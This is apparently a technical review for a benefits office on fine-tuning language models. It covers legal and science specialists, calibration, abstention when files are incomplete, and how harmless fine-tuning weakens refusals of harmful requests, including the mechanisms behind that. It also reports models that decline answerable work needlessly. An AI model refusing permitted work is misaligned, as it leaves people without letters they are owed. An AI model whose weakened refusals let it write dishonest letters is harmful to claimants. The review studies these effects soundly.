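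Small models often favor one answer position, such as the first, so the researchers rotated the options through all four positions and counted a question as correct only if the model chose the right answer every time. Random guessing would achieve this on 0.39% of questions. By this standard, Llama-3.2-1B rose from 15.6% to 34.8% on the English examination. With the options in one fixed order, it gained only 1.8 points across both languages, so much of the improvement apparently came from choosing more consistently when the options moved.

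### Whether tuned models rely more on the law

The examination's answer keys do not include the section of law that decides each question, so a wrong answer could result from a failed search. To remove that uncertainty, the team wrote 150 new questions and paired each with the governing section and four others from the same act. Two reviewers with legal training confirmed every answer. The researchers then scored the models directly, with all four option orders, under three conditions: no law, all five sections, and the five sections with the governing one replaced by another from the same act.

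Supplying the law raised the accuracy of five of the six parents by 14.7 to 19.3 points. When the researchers replaced only the governing section, those five lost 8.0 to 15.3 points, so they were using that section and not just benefiting from legal text in general. Fine-tuning had uneven effects. These are the percentages of correct answers before and after it, with the average of the three training runs as the "after" figure:

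| Model | Without law | With law | Change in the benefit of law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 28.7 → 44.9 | 27.3 → 41.8 | −1.8 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 38.7 → 52.0 | 57.3 → 71.8 | +1.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 50.7 → 53.8 | 68.0 → 70.2 | −0.9 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 57.3 → 60.0 | 76.7 → 78.4 | −0.9 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 70.0 → 58.9 | 84.7 → 78.7 | +5.1 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 76.7 → 69.1 | 94.0 → 91.1 | +4.7 |

The two weakest parent models gained most, and the two strongest got worse when law was excluded. This may not be a general rule, since there were only six models, from different families. Gemma had also overfitted, meaning it fitted the training examples much better than similar ones it had not seen.

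The last column is a difference-in-differences estimate. It measures how much the law helps after fine-tuning and subtracts how much it helped before:

(tuned with law − tuned without law) − (parent with law − parent without law)

For Qwen3.5-4B this gives

(91.1 − 69.1) − (94.0 − 76.7) = 22.0 − 17.3 = +4.7 points.

The result is positive only because fine-tuning lowered this model's score by 7.6 points without the law and by 2.9 points with it, which widened the gap between the two conditions. The 95% confidence interval for the change in the gap runs from −2.0 to +11.1, and the intervals for the other five models also include zero. Mahadi and colleagues therefore found no detectable rise in reliance on the governing section, but the intervals are so wide that they could have missed an increase of several points.

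The results differed somewhat on the bar examination, where three of the weaker models gained 5.1 to 7.1 points more from retrieved law after fine-tuning than before. This evidence is weaker because nobody knows whether the search found the governing section for those questions. The training may also have been poorly suited to the test. Each test question came with five sections, but each training example came with only the one it needed, because five would have exceeded the limits of the team's hardware. Training on five might have taught the models to pick out the right one.

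In five of the six models, giving the untuned parent model the right law helped more than fine-tuning did, which may be the more useful comparison for an office choosing where to spend its effort. The untuned Qwen3.5-4B answered 94.0% of the questions correctly when given the law, while its tuned version answered 69.1% correctly without it.

### Science models and their parents

Developers of science models also promise expertise. *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* (Abu Ahmad, Rauscher and colleagues, 2026) compares seven of these models with the general models they were built from. Its test, SciFactCheck, consists of 2,500 concepts from five broad fields, including engineering and the humanities. For each concept, a model wrote a paragraph of about 200 words without access to documents, then listed references for it.

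The researchers split each paragraph into single claims and used another model to check them against a survey paper or encyclopedia article on the concept. For three of the pairs, they also checked claims against web search results. They looked up the references in CrossRef, a large registry of publications. Another program rated how firmly each sentence was worded, from 1 to 6. They measured internal confidence as the average log probability that the model assigned to the words it wrote. This reflects the model's confidence in its wording but doesn't measure how well calibrated it was.

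According to the abstract, the science models are less reliable for all types of hallucination, and they are less confident internally while sounding more assertive. Averaged over all the models, the figures support this. The separate pairs are more mixed:

| Parent → science model | Claims supported by survey (score) | Real references (score) | Wording | Internal confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
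| Llama 3.1 8B → OpenScholar 8B | 0.650 → 0.628 | 0.400 → 0.327 | no clear change | lower |
| Qwen2.5 7B → SciLitLLM 7B | 0.652 → 0.598 | 0.250 → 0.212 | less firm | lower |
| Qwen2.5 14B → SciLitLLM 14B | 0.667 → 0.604 | 0.323 → 0.278 | less firm | higher |
| Qwen3 8B → S1-Base 8B | 0.671 → 0.605 | 0.274 → 0.164 | firmer | lower |
| Qwen3 32B → S1-Base 32B | 0.660 → 0.608 | 0.373 → 0.231 | firmer | higher |
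| Tulu 2 7B → SciTulu 7B | 0.627 → 0.632 | 0.059 → 0.013 | firmer | lower |
| Tulu 2 70B → SciTulu 70B | 0.656 → 0.655 | 0.300 → 0.177 | firmer | higher |

Only the references got worse in every pair. The survey-based score fell in five pairs and did not change significantly in the two Tulu pairs. Against web search results, OpenScholar did better than its parent, SciLitLLM 7B did worse, and SciTulu 70B did very slightly worse. On average across the group, specialist training made the models' wording firmer and lowered their internal confidence, but these changes occurred together in only two of the seven pairs, and no model's average firmness changed by more than 0.07 points.

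The size of the factual losses is consistent with the controlled experiments. The four SciLitLLM and S1-Base models underwent continued pretraining on scientific texts before supervised fine-tuning, and their survey-based scores each fell by 0.05 to 0.07. The other three models had only supervised fine-tuning, and none fell by more than about 0.02. Training on large amounts of unfamiliar material may have damaged knowledge inherited from the parent models. But the two groups also differ in their parent models and training examples, and seven pairs are too few to separate these causes.

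Even the result for references needs some care. The score combines the share of references that are real with a measure of whether the model supplied enough of them, set at five. A model that gives two references, both real, has a precision of 1 and a recall of 2/5, which yields

2 × 1 × 0.4 / (1 + 0.4) = 0.57.

SciTulu 70B gave 2.1 references on average, compared with its parent's 5.1, so part of its lower score may reflect shorter lists rather than more invented references. The check is fairly reliable, since its results matched a human's on 90% of 115 references, but it tests only whether a publication exists, not whether it supports the paragraph.

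The factual scores are less well supported. In a pilot study of claims from two general models, the survey-based check matched human judgments 61% of the time, barely better than chance given how often each verdict occurred. The web-based check matched them 69% of the time, and the human annotators agreed with each other on 72% of claims.

### How specialist models age

Whether a specialist model beats general models depends on the date of the comparison. *Modeling Legal Reasoning* (2023) reports some of the widest leads for specialist models. On two tasks of labeling the reasoning in legal texts, fine-tuned classifiers reached macro F1 scores of 0.82 and 0.70, while GPT-4, given instructions, reached 0.46 and 0.22. Macro F1 runs from 0 to 1 and gives rare categories as much weight as common ones. Such classifiers can be very small, like the 110-million-weight LegalBERT that *LAMUS* (2026)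 includes in a similar comparison. But GPT-4 dates from 2023, so its results are poor evidence of how general models perform in 2026.

*LawBench* (2023) compared 51 models on 20 Chinese legal tasks. GPT-4, a general model, came first by a wide margin, ahead of all nine models with legal training. WisdomInterrogatory, a legal model built on the 7-billion-parameter Baichuan, later did slightly better than GPT-4o on one narrow measure, quoting 18.1% of statutes correctly in the LegalHalBench tests.

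Hu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested WisdomInterrogatory again for *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs*. They used ChJGBench, a set of 3,462 real Chinese cases in which a model must, for example, find the applicable provisions, identify the disputed issues and predict the charge or the payment the court ordered. They also trained two newer parents on legal reasoning. The average scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, were as follows:

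| Model | Legal training | Score |
|---|---|---|
| WisdomInterrogatory | yes, on an older parent | 0.37 |
| DISC-LawLLM-7B | yes, on an older parent | 0.45 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | none | 0.34 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | new training | 0.65 |
| Qwen3 8B | none | 0.64 |
| Qwen3 8B | new training | 0.78 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | none | 0.75 |

An untuned 8-billion-parameter Qwen model scored far above two legal models of similar size. The untuned Llama 3.1 8B, also newer than the legal models, scored below both, so being newer was not enough. The team concludes that legal training may achieve little when the base model is weak at general reasoning and following instructions. Their own legal model, newly trained from Qwen, beat every general model in the comparison, which suggests that specialization itself was not the problem.

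The training method had improved as well. Hu, Xiao and colleagues used 2.73 million examples from Chinese judicial documents, each with a chain of reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, a general model from China. The reasoning is often several times longer than the answer, so ordinary supervised fine-tuning gives it most of the weight. They averaged the prediction error over each part separately:

L = λ × (average error on the reasoning) + (1 − λ) × (average error on the answer)

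A smaller λ puts more weight on the final answer. Reinforcement learning then rewarded correct answers and, for limited periods, things like citing statutes that exist. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the same data had already raised Qwen3 8B from 0.64 to 0.74, so the refinements account for less than a third of the total gain.

The advantage also appeared only on certain tasks. The trained Qwen model correctly answered 68.8% of questions about judicial ethics in New York, while the general model GPT-5.1 correctly answered 83.6%. The commercial models in the comparison date from 2025, and their makers have since released stronger ones.

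*Chinese Labor Law Large Language Model Benchmark* (2026) reports a similar ranking in a field closer to benefits work. A new labor-law model averaged 0.68 over twelve tasks, compared with 0.61 for the best general model and 0.29 for the best earlier legal model.

An office that buys or trains a specialist model should therefore expect its advantage to be temporary. The office can reuse the training examples on a better base model, but not a LoRA adapter, which contains corrections to one particular set of weights. Each new base model means another round of training and testing, and the office would have to include the latest general model in the test to find out whether the round was worth the money.

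### What before-and-after comparisons miss

Legal fine-tuning can teach statutes, vocabulary, answer length, a citation style and a response format all at once. To find out which of these produced a gain, researchers need other versions of the model, such as one trained on the same format with questions from another field. Bashir and colleagues took a step in this direction with their two German training sets, keeping the parent models and settings the same and changing only the examples. The science models differ from their parents in too many ways for anyone to isolate a cause.

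The graders are another weakness. Hu, Gan and colleagues used GPT-4-turbo to write training answers and to judge the truth of the advice, and Jang and colleagues used GPT-4o to write some of the training questions and answers and to grade the results. A model trained on a grader's prose may score better simply because it writes like the grader. Lawyers checked samples of the scores in the Chinese study, and their ratings agreed closely with the measure of correct statutes but less closely with the truth scores.

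A higher average score can also hide new errors. Suppose the benefits office tests both versions of its model on 1,000 old claims, and the parent model gets 800 right and the tuned model 830. The tuned model may have corrected 30 errors and introduced none, or corrected 130 and introduced 100. If most of those 100 new errors involve the same kind of household, the tuned model has a systematic fault that would affect every such household.

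Mahadi and colleagues used McNemar's test, which counts only the cases that one version got right and the other got wrong. With 130 improvements and 100 declines, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 6% of the time. On the bar examination, they ran 12 of these tests for each model and corrected for the number of tests. All 12 differences were significant for Llama-3.2-1B, 7 for Qwen3.5-0.8B, and none for Qwen3.5-2B or Gemma. Even a significant result does not show which cases got worse, so the office would have to read the letters that did.

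A test also reveals changes only in the behavior it allows. Mahadi and colleagues removed the governing section and left five others. A careful officer in the model's place would have asked for the missing law. But their scoring compared only the probabilities of the letters A to D, so a model could not get credit for recognizing that it lacked the section it needed.

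## Tests of calibration and of declining to answer

An office can tolerate a model that is sometimes wrong if officers know which drafts to check. The model might attach a confidence level to each draft, so that officers read the doubtful ones more closely, or it might decline to write a letter and name the document it needs. Accuracy scores don't measure how well a model does either. A tuned model can get more old claims right than the model it was tuned from while giving officers less warning of its errors.

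### Measuring calibration

Language models express confidence in three ways. They assign probabilities to the tokens of an answer, which software can read but an officer cannot. They can also state a percentage, such as "I am 80% sure", or convey confidence through tone, by hedging or asserting something flatly. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, stress that these are not interchangeable, since a model can have well-calibrated token probabilities and badly calibrated percentages, or the reverse. The science models' wording became firmer on average, while their internal confidence fell.

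The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort N answers into M bins by confidence, and in each bin compare the average confidence with the share of answers that are right. ECE is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

ECE = Σ (|Bₘ| / N) · |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

Suppose a model reads ten leases for the benefits office. It is 95% confident in five of its readings and 65% confident in the other five.

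| Confidence | Readings | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5 | 4 | 80% | 15 points |
| 65% | 5 | 2 | 40% | 25 points |

ECE = (5/10 × 0.15) + (5/10 × 0.25) = 0.20

A model can have a low ECE without helping officers decide which leases to reread. If this one had given 60% confidence to all ten readings, its ECE would be zero, because six of the ten are right. Two other measures can reveal this problem. The Brier score is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. It would be 0.24 if the model gave 60% every time, and a better 0.20 if it gave 80% for the first five leases and 40% for the rest. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

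An office will probably have to measure its parent model's calibration itself. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in the public reports on nine widely used models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

### Calibration before and after training

The clearest losses appear when developers turn a base model into an assistant. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared six base models with the finished assistants on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. These are the ECE values:

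| Model | Token probabilities: base → assistant | Stated percentages: base → assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.07 → 0.17 | 0.35 → 0.51 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.06 → 0.11 | 0.17 → 0.41 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.04 → 0.24 | 0.45 → 0.65 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.04 → 0.14 | 0.40 → 0.68 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 → 0.42 | 0.46 → 0.71 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.10 → 0.25 | 0.52 → 0.68 |

Accuracy rose in every pair, by about 5 points on average. The stated percentages look especially bad partly because the team asked for a percentage for each of the four options, three of which are always wrong.

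In the same experiments, the assistants assigned higher confidence to an answer when it appeared as their own earlier reply than when the identical answer appeared in the user's message. When they stated confidence as a percentage, the difference averaged 18 points. An office could therefore easily improve a model's confidence figure for a draft by presenting the draft as somebody else's work.

Some assistants are better calibrated than their base models. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) compared eight pairs of base models and assistants on sorting users' requests by purpose. Five assistants had a higher expected calibration error (ECE) than their base model, and three had a lower one. For Qwen2.5 7B, ECE fell from 0.173 in the base model to 0.066 in the assistant.

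Developers combine several kinds of training, so these pairs cannot show which kind does the damage. *Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026) compared three kinds by applying each separately to the finished Qwen3 4B assistant, using the same data. One was GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that here rewarded correct answers.

| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
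| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

Their explanation starts with what each method rewards. Supervised fine-tuning rewards a model most when its probabilities match the frequencies in the training data. If officers approved 80% of a certain kind of claim, the ideal probability of "approved" is 0.8. Reinforcement learning and DPO favor the better answer even when it is only slightly better, and repeated updates push its probability toward 1.

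This result is probably better than an office would get from its own fine-tuning. The training data covered the same seven tasks as the test. It also included examples in which the model labeled its own answer correct or incorrect, which an archive of benefits letters does not contain.

Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, also found that supervised fine-tuning can repair calibration, up to a point. They started with four preference-trained assistants with ECEs of 0.14 to 0.20. Fine-tuning on 3,000 multiple-choice questions lowered these to 0.02 to 0.07 on similar questions and slightly improved accuracy. When the team also trained the models to predict the text of the questions, the Llama model's accuracy rose from 62% to 83%, but its ECE fell only to 0.09, even with an added penalty for miscalibration. Without the penalty, accuracy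 was even higher but calibration was poor.

*Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) most closely matches an office's situation. It covers six models fine-tuned on translation, reading comprehension or mathematics, and uses 12 confidence scores based on token probabilities or on how well repeated answers agree. It measures how much the quality of the remaining answers rises as the least confident are discarded, which is similar in purpose to AUROC. Of the 216 combinations of model, task and score, 112 got worse after fine-tuning (43 of them by a statistically significant amount) and 104 got better (47 significantly). Nothing about the untuned model predicted whether a combination would get better or worse.

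Some of this change may reflect the untuned models' unfamiliarity with the tasks. Only two of the 216 combinations got significantly worse between the first and last epochs of training. But the scores also depended on how closely an answer resembled the training data, regardless of its quality. In a benefits office, a letter might get a high score because it followed the standard form, even if the household's circumstances were unusual.

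Dataset size and training method also affect calibration, though less predictably. In *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026), overconfidence after fine-tuning was worst on the smallest dataset, which suggests that offices with few examples are at greater risk. Choosing an adapter instead of full fine-tuning does not reliably protect calibration. *HypeLoRA* (2026) reports that LoRA gave better calibration on two language tasks and worse on two others. An office should therefore expect fine-tuning to change its model's calibration, and should measure the change on its own files after every round.

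### Answering with a document missing

Most calibration tests use questions that have an answer. But a model used for benefits letters will also be given some files from which nobody could write a correct letter, and in those cases whether it declines to write one matters more than its confidence score. *Beyond Case Law* (Chae, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test of this, SearchFireSafety, built from South Korea's fire-safety rules.

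Those rules form a hierarchy. An act sets out principles, and the decrees, rules and technical standards below it supply the details, often by referring to one another. For example, under the fire-safety decree, a floor is "windowless" if its openings total no more than 1/30 of its floor area, but floor area is defined in a separate decree under the Building Act, which measures it to the centerlines of the walls.

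The team divided 131 statutes and regulations, as they stood on April 30, 2025, into 4,467 short documents and mapped the citations between them. GPT-4o then wrote multiple-choice questions about pairs of linked documents, each meant to require both documents to answer. The team discarded 1,076 questions that were answerable from the first document alone and 58 that were unanswerable even with both. They also removed badly formed questions, which left 3,395.

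Each model answered the questions without documents, with both documents, and with only the first. In the last case the right choice was always the option that the given information was insufficient. The instructions told the models to rely only on the documents and to choose that option if the answer was not there. The results, in percent, were as follows:

| Model | No documents: correct | Both: correct | Both: wrong | Both: abstained | One: abstained (correct) |
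|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exaone 3.5 7.8B | 58.4 | 81.7 | 10.2 | 8.1 | 52.3 |
| HyperClovaX 14B | 65.1 | 84.5 | 10.2 | 5.3 | 43.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 56.3 | 79.5 | 14.9 | 5.7 | 51.3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 60.5 | 86.1 | 9.5 | 4.5 | 54.4 |
| GPT-4o | 66.6 | 85.2 | 1.3 | 13.4 | 72.1 |

When given both documents, Qwen3 32B and GPT-4o scored less than a point apart. With one document missing, Qwen3 32B gave an unsupported answer to 46% of the questions and GPT-4o to 28%. GPT-4o's caution also led it to abstain on 13% of the questions it had enough information to answer.

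Chae and colleagues then gave two of the models, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 32B, continued pretraining on legal text. Accuracy rose when the models had no documents and when they had both, but they abstained less often when one was missing. This result is reported only in a figure. The two runs used very different LoRA adapters, one of rank 256 across all the main layers and the other of rank 16 on two attention matrices, so their agreement is some evidence that the result doesn't depend on a particular adapter setup.

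The cause is less certain because the team did not train a comparison model on the same amount of general text. That would show whether the legal content weakened abstention or whether any further training on raw text does so. The scoring also counts every answer given without the second document as a failure, even if it is correct. A model that learned the Building Act's definition of floor area in training might pick the right option from memory. Since the legal training improved the models' memory of the law, some of the answers that replaced abstentions may have been correct. Those answers still broke the instructions, and in a benefits letter they would rest on a rule that nobody had looked up.

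Abstaining is easier in a multiple-choice test than in office work, because the test lists it as an option and the instructions point to it. A model drafting a letter has to notice on its own that there is something it doesn't know.

Another part of SearchFireSafety shows that gaps of this kind are common in practice. For 876 real questions that people had put to the National Fire Agency, the better of two standard search models found only 54% of the relevant documents in its first ten results. Chae and colleagues then gave extra weight to documents that the top results cite, which raised the figure by 1 point for that model and from 48.7% to 53.3% for the weaker one. GPT-4o answered the same questions correctly 24.5% of the time without documents, 44.0% with five retrieved documents, and 59.0% with the relevant documents supplied. GPT-4o also graded these answers, but its grades matched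 human ones 88% of the time.

*AbstentionBench* (2025) reports that post-training made the Tülu models abstain more often when they should, except on questions that left out necessary context. The reinforcement learning stage, which rewarded verifiably correct answers, reduced abstention.

### Errors in 50,000 letters

Suppose the benefits office drafts 50,000 letters a year, and 5,000 of the files lack a document. A general model makes errors in 4% of letters from complete files and abstains on 72% of incomplete files, as GPT-4o did in the Korean test. A tuned model makes errors in 2% of letters from complete files but abstains on 50% of incomplete ones. The 4% and 2% error rates are invented. Assume that every letter written from an incomplete file is wrong and that officers catch none of the mistakes.

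| | General model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong letters from 45,000 complete files | 1,800 | 900 |
| Wrong letters from 5,000 incomplete files | 1,400 | 2,500 |
| Total | 3,200 | 3,400 |

The tuned model makes half as many errors as the untuned model on complete files, but it sends 200 more wrong letters overall. If the office had tested only complete files, it would have chosen the tuned model.

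The result depends on how many files are incomplete. If s is their share of all files, the two models send equally many wrong letters when

0.04(1 − s) + 0.28s = 0.02(1 − s) + 0.50s,

which gives s ≈ 8.3%, or about 4,170 files. Below that, the tuned model does better. It also does better if half the letters written from incomplete files happen to be right, since the totals then become 2,500 for the general model and 2,150 for the tuned one.

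Needless abstention is a separate problem. If the general model declined 13.4% of complete files, as GPT-4o did, staff would have to write about 6,000 letters that it could have drafted.

### Adjusting confidence after training

Temperature scaling is the simplest remedy for overconfidence and leaves the weights alone. Before a model chooses among possible answers, it gives each one a raw score z. Temperature scaling divides these scores by a number T before converting them to probabilities:

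pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σ exp(zⱼ/T)

A value of T above 1 brings the probabilities closer together. With two options and T = 2, a confidence of 95% becomes 81%. The office would choose the T that gives the lowest ECE on a set of files with known outcomes. The order of the options stays the same, so accuracy does not change.

Xiao and colleagues tested it on their four preference-trained assistants, first on questions like those used to set T and then on a different science exam. The ECE values before and after scaling were:

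| Assistant | Similar questions | Different exam |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (Tulu version) | 0.195 → 0.113 | 0.121 → 0.068 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.142 → 0.060 | 0.085 → 0.022 |
| Olmo 2 7B | 0.156 → 0.067 | 0.133 → 0.116 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.201 → 0.080 | 0.132 → 0.099 |

For Olmo 2 and Mistral, much of the benefit disappeared on the different exam. An office that set T using heating allowance claims would need to check it again on rent claims. Temperature scaling uses one number to correct a general excess of confidence, so it adds no information about which answers are wrong. If officers check every draft below 90%, they will have more drafts to check after scaling, including many correct ones.

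Stated percentages need a different correction. Isotonic regression replaces each one with the accuracy of past answers at that confidence level, and never ranks a less confident answer above a more confident one. In *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026), it reduced the calibration error of Olmo 3 7B's stated confidence from 0.32 to 0.04 on trivia questions, but only from 0.29 to 0.16 on competition mathematics.

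Label smoothing instead acts during fine-tuning, setting the target probability of the correct token slightly below 1 and spreading the remainder over the other tokens. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) reports lower calibration error for every model and dataset it covers, with little loss of accuracy. Xiao and colleagues saw much less benefit on three of their four models. On Mistral, for instance, ECE fell only from 0.201 to 0.187.

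### Training on "I don't know" examples

None of those corrections makes a model decline to answer when it should. *Purging the Gray Zone* (2026) describes the usual way to teach this, which is to replace the answer to each training question that the model gets wrong with an admission of ignorance. Gekhman and colleagues tried a similar method.

That method teaches a model to recognize what it doesn't know from memory, but a benefits model needs to notice when a file is incomplete. The office could make suitable examples from its archive by removing the June pay slip from a complete file and using a request for the slip as the target response.

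In *DeclineCraft*, Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) measured the downsides of training models to abstain from answering. They used the video game Minecraft because its makers keep adding items, so older documents and models lack the answers to questions about new ones. The test has 300 questions about features documented after March 31, 2025, and 700 whose answers are in the earlier documents. For each question, a model received five passages from the earlier documents and could also use its own knowledge.

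A model could also wrongly deny the premise instead of abstaining or inventing an answer, and the researchers counted such replies as failures. When asked about copper horse armor, which was new, Qwen3 32B replied that no such item existed. A model in a benefits office might similarly tell a claimant that a regulation passed last month does not exist. Across 27 models, neither larger size nor a later release date was associated with better abstention.

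They also tested three models that other teams had fine-tuned to abstain. Two of them, called Trust-Align, had learned through preference training to answer only from the supplied documents. The smaller one, with 3 billion weights, abstained on 89.3% of the unanswerable questions, compared with 35.7% for its parent. But it attempted only 43.6% of the 700 answerable questions, and its accuracy across all 700 was 22.7%, down from its parent's 49.1%. If it attempted the same share of the benefits office's 45,000 complete files, it would return about 25,000 of them unanswered. The 7-billion-weight version had nearly the same problem.

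Part of the problem may be that Trust-Align trains models not to answer from memory, which this test allows. That cannot explain most of the needless abstentions, since the search returned the passage containing the answer for 91% of the answerable questions. The smaller model was also bad at choosing which questions to decline. Its parent scored 43% on the questions the smaller model declined, not far below the parent's 49% on all questions.

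The third model, Abstain-R1, did better. *Abstain-R1* (2026) describes fine-tuning a 3-billion-weight Qwen model on a roughly even mix of answerable and unanswerable questions, then using reinforcement learning. The resulting model abstained correctly on 87.7% of the unanswerable questions and attempted 73.1% of the answerable ones. However, much of this performance came from its instructions. When Thakur and colleagues gave the same instructions to the Qwen model without this training, its correct abstention rose from 35.7% to 75.7%, and it attempted 75.9% of the answerable questions. It therefore makes sense for an office to try better instructions before paying for this kind of training.

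A model that learns to decline to answer in one field may not do so in another. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* cites earlier work in which instruction tuning had limited success in getting models to abstain across subjects. For example, a model trained to ask for missing pay slips might still write a letter without asking for a missing lease.

### Rewards that score stated confidence

Ordinary reinforcement learning for question answering gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Abstaining also earns 0, so guessing is never worse. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model state a confidence q, from 0 to 1, along with its answer, and subtract a penalty based on the Brier score:

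R = c − (q − c)²

Here c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A wrong answer scores −0.81 at 90% confidence and −0.01 at 10%. A right answer scores 0.99 at 90% confidence and 0.19 at 10%.

If an answer has probability p of being right, its average reward is highest, at p², when the stated confidence q equals p. The model therefore earns the most by choosing the answer most likely to be right and reporting its true chance of success. Not every scoring rule rewards choosing the most likely answer. With a logarithmic penalty, an answer with a 30% chance of being right would earn −0.31 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence would earn 0.

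The team trained Qwen2.5 7B on 20,000 questions that required combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one paragraph from a third of the questions and both from another third. These gaps resemble missing documents in a benefits file. The last two columns show average results on six other tests of general knowledge, mathematics and science.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Accuracy, other tests | ECE, other tests |
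|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained base | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Ordinary rewards | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Confidence-scoring rewards | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

On the training task, the new reward nearly eliminated calibration error and lowered accuracy by about 1 point. On unfamiliar tests, it halved the base model's calibration error, but the remaining error of 21 points is still too large for an officer to trust the percentages as stated.

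Supervised training can also make a model's stated confidence more accurate. *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that GPT-4.1-mini, after fine-tuning to state its confidence, was better calibrated both on new questions from the fields used in training and on tests from other fields, including the legal benchmark LegalBench.

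A model trained this way still answers every question, so the office decides how much needless abstention to accept when it sets the threshold for sending a draft to an officer. That choice is harder than an ECE of 0.03 suggests, because Damani and colleagues' model had an AUROC of 0.69 on its training task. A wrong answer had higher confidence than a right one in nearly a third of comparisons, so any threshold that stops most wrong drafts will also stop many good ones.

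*Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) puts the threshold for answering into the instructions. Each question comes with a sentence stating the level of risk, and the reward for "I don't know" varies with that level from 0.2 to 0.8. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, a reward of 0.8 makes answering worthwhile only when the model is more than 80% likely to be right. The office could then ask for more caution on a denial than on a request for a form. The trained model also says "I don't know" to answerable questions that are too hard for it. Many abstention tests would count those responses as needless, but they are better for a claimant than a wrong letter.

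## Tests of whether tuned models still refuse harmful requests

Researchers test whether fine-tuning weakens refusals by sending the same few hundred harmful requests to the original model and the tuned one, then comparing how many each answers. A model that stops refusing will write whatever letter its user asks for, including one that rejects a valid claim for an invented reason.

### Early results with harmless training data

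Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, found that ordinary, harmless training data can weaken refusals. They fine-tuned two chat models, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat, for one epoch on public collections of everyday instructions and answers. Alpaca and Dolly contain only text. LLaVA-Instruct concerns images, and the team used it only for Llama. They then sent each model 330 harmful requests, 30 for each of 11 uses that OpenAI's and Meta's policies prohibit, and had GPT-4 rate every answer from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. These are the percentages of answers with the worst rating:

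| Model | Training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 0.0% | 18.8% |

The losses were uneven, with malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning consistently among the weakest categories after training. Fraud and economic harm are close to benefits work. The experiment shows that harmless data can weaken refusals, but both models are now obsolete, so it doesn't show how much such data would weaken them in a current model.

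### Why harmless examples can weaken refusals

Qi and colleagues suggested that a model may forget its safety training, or that practice in being helpful may work against its training to be harmless. Later researchers have proposed more specific mechanisms.

One reason fine-tuning can weaken refusals is that they depend heavily on the first few words of an answer. An answer that starts with "I can't" usually continues as a refusal, while one that starts with "Dear Ms. Ortiz" usually continues as a letter. Earlier research that Paramkusham cites found that safety training often affects mainly these first few tokens. Every letter in the benefits archive trains the model to start with "Dear". Suppose that the parent model, when asked for a dishonest letter, starts with "Dear" 3% of the time and otherwise refuses. If fine-tuning multiplies the odds of "Dear" by ten, the share of dishonest letters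 rises to 24%.

Another mechanism is that safety and general ability depend on overlapping weights. Other work that Paramkusham cites found no clean separation between weight changes that affect safety and those that affect general ability, so an office can't simply freeze a set of "safety weights" and train the rest.

The third mechanism concerns a pattern inside the model. At each layer, the model represents a request as a long list of numbers. Researchers average these lists over many harmful requests and over many harmless ones, then subtract:

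r = (average for harmful requests) − (average for harmless requests)

The refusal direction is a pattern that, when added to a model's internal activity, can make the model refuse even a harmless request. Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, compared Llama-2-7b-Chat with a version that other developers had fine-tuned on medical data. The medical version separated harmful from harmless requests less clearly, and its signal along the refusal direction was about a quarter weaker. Almost none of this loss came from the weights of the layer where they measured it, so earlier layers must have been passing on a weaker signal. Adding back the original model's refusal direction still worked, which suggests that fine-tuning had weakened the refusal mechanism without erasing it.

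These accounts are compatible. A weaker internal signal of harm would make a refusal less likely to win the contest over the first word.

### How much small choices change the result

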